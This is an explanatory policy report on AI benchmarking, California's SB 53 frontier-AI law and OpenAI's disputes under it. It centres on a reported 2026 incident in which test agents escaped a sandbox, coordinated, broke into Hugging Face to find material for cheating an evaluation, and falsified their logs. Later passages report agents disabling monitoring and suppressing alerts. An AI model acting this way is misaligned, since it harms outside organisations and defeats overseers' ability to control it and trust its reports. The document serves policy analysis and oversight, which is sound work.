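Ulurmak and Kurban start from Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A benchmark score stands in for an ability, and the reward in training stands in for what the developer wants. If people or training methods optimize hard for either one, it can rise while the thing it stands for does not. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat cheating models and inflated benchmark scores as related problems, though they do not claim that the two have a single cause.

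A combined score can hide such a failure. Suppose one developer gets 90 out of 100 for its model's abilities, 80 for disclosure and 10 for behaviour, and another gets 60 for each. Both average 60, but few people would trust the first developer's model with their bank account. COMPL-AI, the earlier attempt to turn the EU AI Act into tests, also mixed different kinds of measure when it counted coding ability towards transparency.

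Ulurmak and Kurban also found no single protocol for testing safety across the leading models. Developers use different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts, all of which can greatly change the result. For example, if an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 15 times has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Two companies with equally vulnerable models could therefore report 5% and 54%.

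Ulurmak and Kurban tried their approach on ten models but call the exercise exploratory, so it does not show that separate scores lead to better decisions. People will use a single number, and a company with three scores could advertise only the highest. A buyer can get round this by setting a minimum for each score. A hospital, for example, might reject any model that lacks a detailed account of its training data or has a high rate of cheating on tests the hospital chose.

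## California's frontier AI law and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution contain rules for models, but developers also write rules for themselves. A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess severe risks from its models and act on the results. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

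### What the law requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most of its duties on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

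| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | On releasing a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
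| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |

A framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. The company decides what the answers are, and the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. A system card can also serve as the transparency report.

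SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

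Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer of that size up to €15 million. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

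Legislators weakened the bill shortly before passing it. Their amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also required companies to report some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further changes. They considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be only a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model too.

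### Judging a company by its own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the commitments in its framework, as well as complete the paperwork. How much this requirement achieves depends on what the company promised.

Suppose two developers test AI agents in isolated environments. The first promises in its framework that an outside firm will inspect its environment every month, while the second promises only "appropriate" precautions. Each arranges ten inspections over a year. The first has broken its framework twice and could owe up to $2 million, while the second has probably complied because it promised less.

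A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to promise little. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives Anthropic as an example. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher's claim that Anthropic designed the compliance framework "to be easy to pass" is a guess about motives, but the incentive exists either way.

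A company can also read its rules narrowly once they become inconvenient. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

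SB 53 also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company could apparently drop a promise, release a model it would have had to hold back under the old version, and announce the change up to 30 days after making it.

Even a company that means to be honest may struggle to judge its own systems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

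Dean Ball, a policy researcher who now works at OpenAI, has defended the law's approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to set good standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules but would not leave the job to the companies either. In US financial reporting, an expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards that companies follow, but AI has no such body yet.

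### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" wording

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its existing rules for managing the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires extra safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without those safeguards.

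OpenAI denied any violation. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts.

This defence works only if OpenAI is right about both the wording and the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. On the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

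OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model. Its reading would have been more convincing if it had clarified the rule earlier, when the answer did not affect a release. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said in the report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

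SB 53 makes a good-faith exception for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework, so good faith would not necessarily excuse a violation of this kind. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the allegation remains unproven.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

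The new framework describes three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. A Tier 1 model on the loss-of-control scale can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model is about as capable as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a Tier 3 model is evading human control. Harmful manipulation is a fourth category, but OpenAI is still working out how to assess it.

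In September the Midas Project made a new allegation, that OpenAI had published no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards did contain evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

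OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations.

The allegation about the tiers is weaker than it first seems. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in every category, but in the framework OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments when it launches a model, but doesn't specify that these will include a tier.

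The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI's framework lists loss of control among the risks it currently estimates, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary somewhere. If it made no assessment, it needs to explain why one was inappropriate or impracticable. The Astra card reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, which bears directly on Tier 2, but it gave no tier, so readers could not tell how serious OpenAI thought this was.

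### The breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking skills. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. The agents had fewer restrictions than usual because their environment was supposed to isolate them from the outside world. They found a way onto the internet and, in July, broke into Hugging Face's servers.

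According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI explained that its AI was looking for "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". Researchers had already seen models cheat on tests by tampering with the scoring software, but this time the cheating harmed another company.

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. In August it published its own report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. According to an account of the findings in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

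OpenAI set limits on what the investigators could examine. They could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them. Their report is therefore useful evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

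Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI had published beforehand

Before July, readers of OpenAI's framework could see that the company took the danger seriously. The framework covers loss of control and states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Readers could not check whether the isolation worked.

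It was also unclear whether the framework applied to a test like this one. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released. They also cover the risk that models used internally might get round oversight, but only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify.

If the Midas Project is right, the system cards for GPT-5.6 contained no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 did not require a public report on the unreleased model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. These reports mainly help people judge whether a model is safe to release, but the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing a model.

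State officials may have known more than the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of an escape or, if it had, what it told the state. Such assessments would have been public if legislators had not changed the bill at the last minute.

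Under a measure based on documentation, OpenAI could have received credit for describing its isolated environments. The description might have been accurate, since an environment can restrict connections by default and still have a flaw. Somebody would have had to test the environment to discover the flaw.

### Why the state did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of incident that developers must report.

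| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries |
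| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

The dispute over deception arises because the agents falsified their logs. The Act exempts deception from the reporting duty only in tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation. If the exception doesn't apply and the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had to report the breach.

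Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human had ordered and concealed some of what they did. That seems a fairly clear sign of greater risk, although officials could reasonably argue that a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Snow gave his view before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

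State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in being proved right. An annual audit might have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, but it could also have taken place months before that environment existed.

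The state does not seem to know how well companies are following the weaker law either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

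IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than any benefit to society would justify.

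Neither of these is a claim under SB 53, and news reports on the complaint do not mention one. Attorney General Bonta has not publicly explained why, but SB 53 would have been a poor fit. It sets no standard for safe testing, and its only remedy against a developer that breaks its rules on frameworks and reports is a financial penalty. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models, secure its test environments, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

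He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

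Bonta's complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests, a count that the company itself gave his office. Not all of these were cyberattacks, and nobody has confirmed each one separately. Among other incidents, the state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

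The deception claim depends on a difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. To win on this point, the state would have to show more than a failed safeguard. A company can honestly describe a precaution that later proves flawed, but it has a much weaker excuse if it keeps repeating the description after learning of the flaw.

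OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the breach, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, though they would not excuse misleading statements by OpenAI. IBTimes UK, reporting on the filing, said no court had yet ruled on any of the allegations.

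### Disclosure as evidence

SB 53 did not prevent the breach or require a report of it, but its supporters value it for the evidence it is meant to produce, which could inform better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments face a dilemma because regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence behind them, which the government can then check.

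In the lawsuit, Bonta cites the count of 80 incidents and OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's finding, published a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Without such disclosures, the state would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face breach was part of a pattern.

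However, SB 53 does not seem to have produced this evidence. OpenAI chose to publish its reports on the breach and to let the outside investigators in. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in October, as part of an investigation under its wider powers. For now, SB 53 itself relies heavily on trusting companies and gives officials limited means to verify what they report. It lets officials receive summaries, review incident reports and sue, but it doesn't let them enter a laboratory or test a model, as the EU's AI Office can.

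The lawsuit may also discourage voluntary disclosure. Bonta criticises OpenAI for a lack of transparency while using its publications against it, so competitors' lawyers might well advise them to publish less. This strengthens the case for a legal duty to disclose, which a company cannot avoid by keeping quiet. But the duty has to cover the important information, and SB 53's duty did not cover the breach, at least as the state interpreted the law.

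Employees are another possible source. SB 53 protects certain workers who warn the authorities, but San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticizes late amendments for restricting who qualifies. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents behaving strangely in May might not have qualified. Covered employees can report violations of the Act as well as catastrophic dangers, so they could tell the state if their company was ignoring its framework.

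Ziosi and her co-authors want California to develop better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They do not claim that SB 53 is sufficient. They disclose that one author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and Ball, one of the report's advisers, to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law.

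### Monitoring and audits

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Its post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls". OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

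This proposal would add a duty defined by legislators rather than companies, which SB 53 mostly lacks. The duty covers the kind of conduct that led to the Hugging Face breach. But monitoring and reporting are separate duties, so if California adopted the proposal without changing its list of reportable incidents, a company could detect a similar break-in and not have to tell the state.

The request may also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said stricter duties could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary.

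In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which KTVU describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California had dropped this idea. An auditor could have settled factual questions in September, such as whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control.

Gallagher points out that audits do not solve the problem of weak rules. In the example of the two developers, an auditor could count the first company's monthly inspections but would have little basis for judging whether the second company's precautions were "appropriate". New York City's hiring law also showed that an audit requirement may achieve little if the authorities barely enforce it.

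Auditors may also lack the methods they need. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a framework that OpenAI proposed for policymakers depends on measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors that do not yet exist and will probably take years to build.

Even without an agreed measure of loss of control, an auditor can already check whether a supposedly isolated environment is cut off from the internet by having a skilled security team try to connect from inside it. OpenAI's framework already lists penetration testing among its security measures. A law could require an independent team to run such a test before each high-risk evaluation, and forbid the evaluation if the team reaches the internet.
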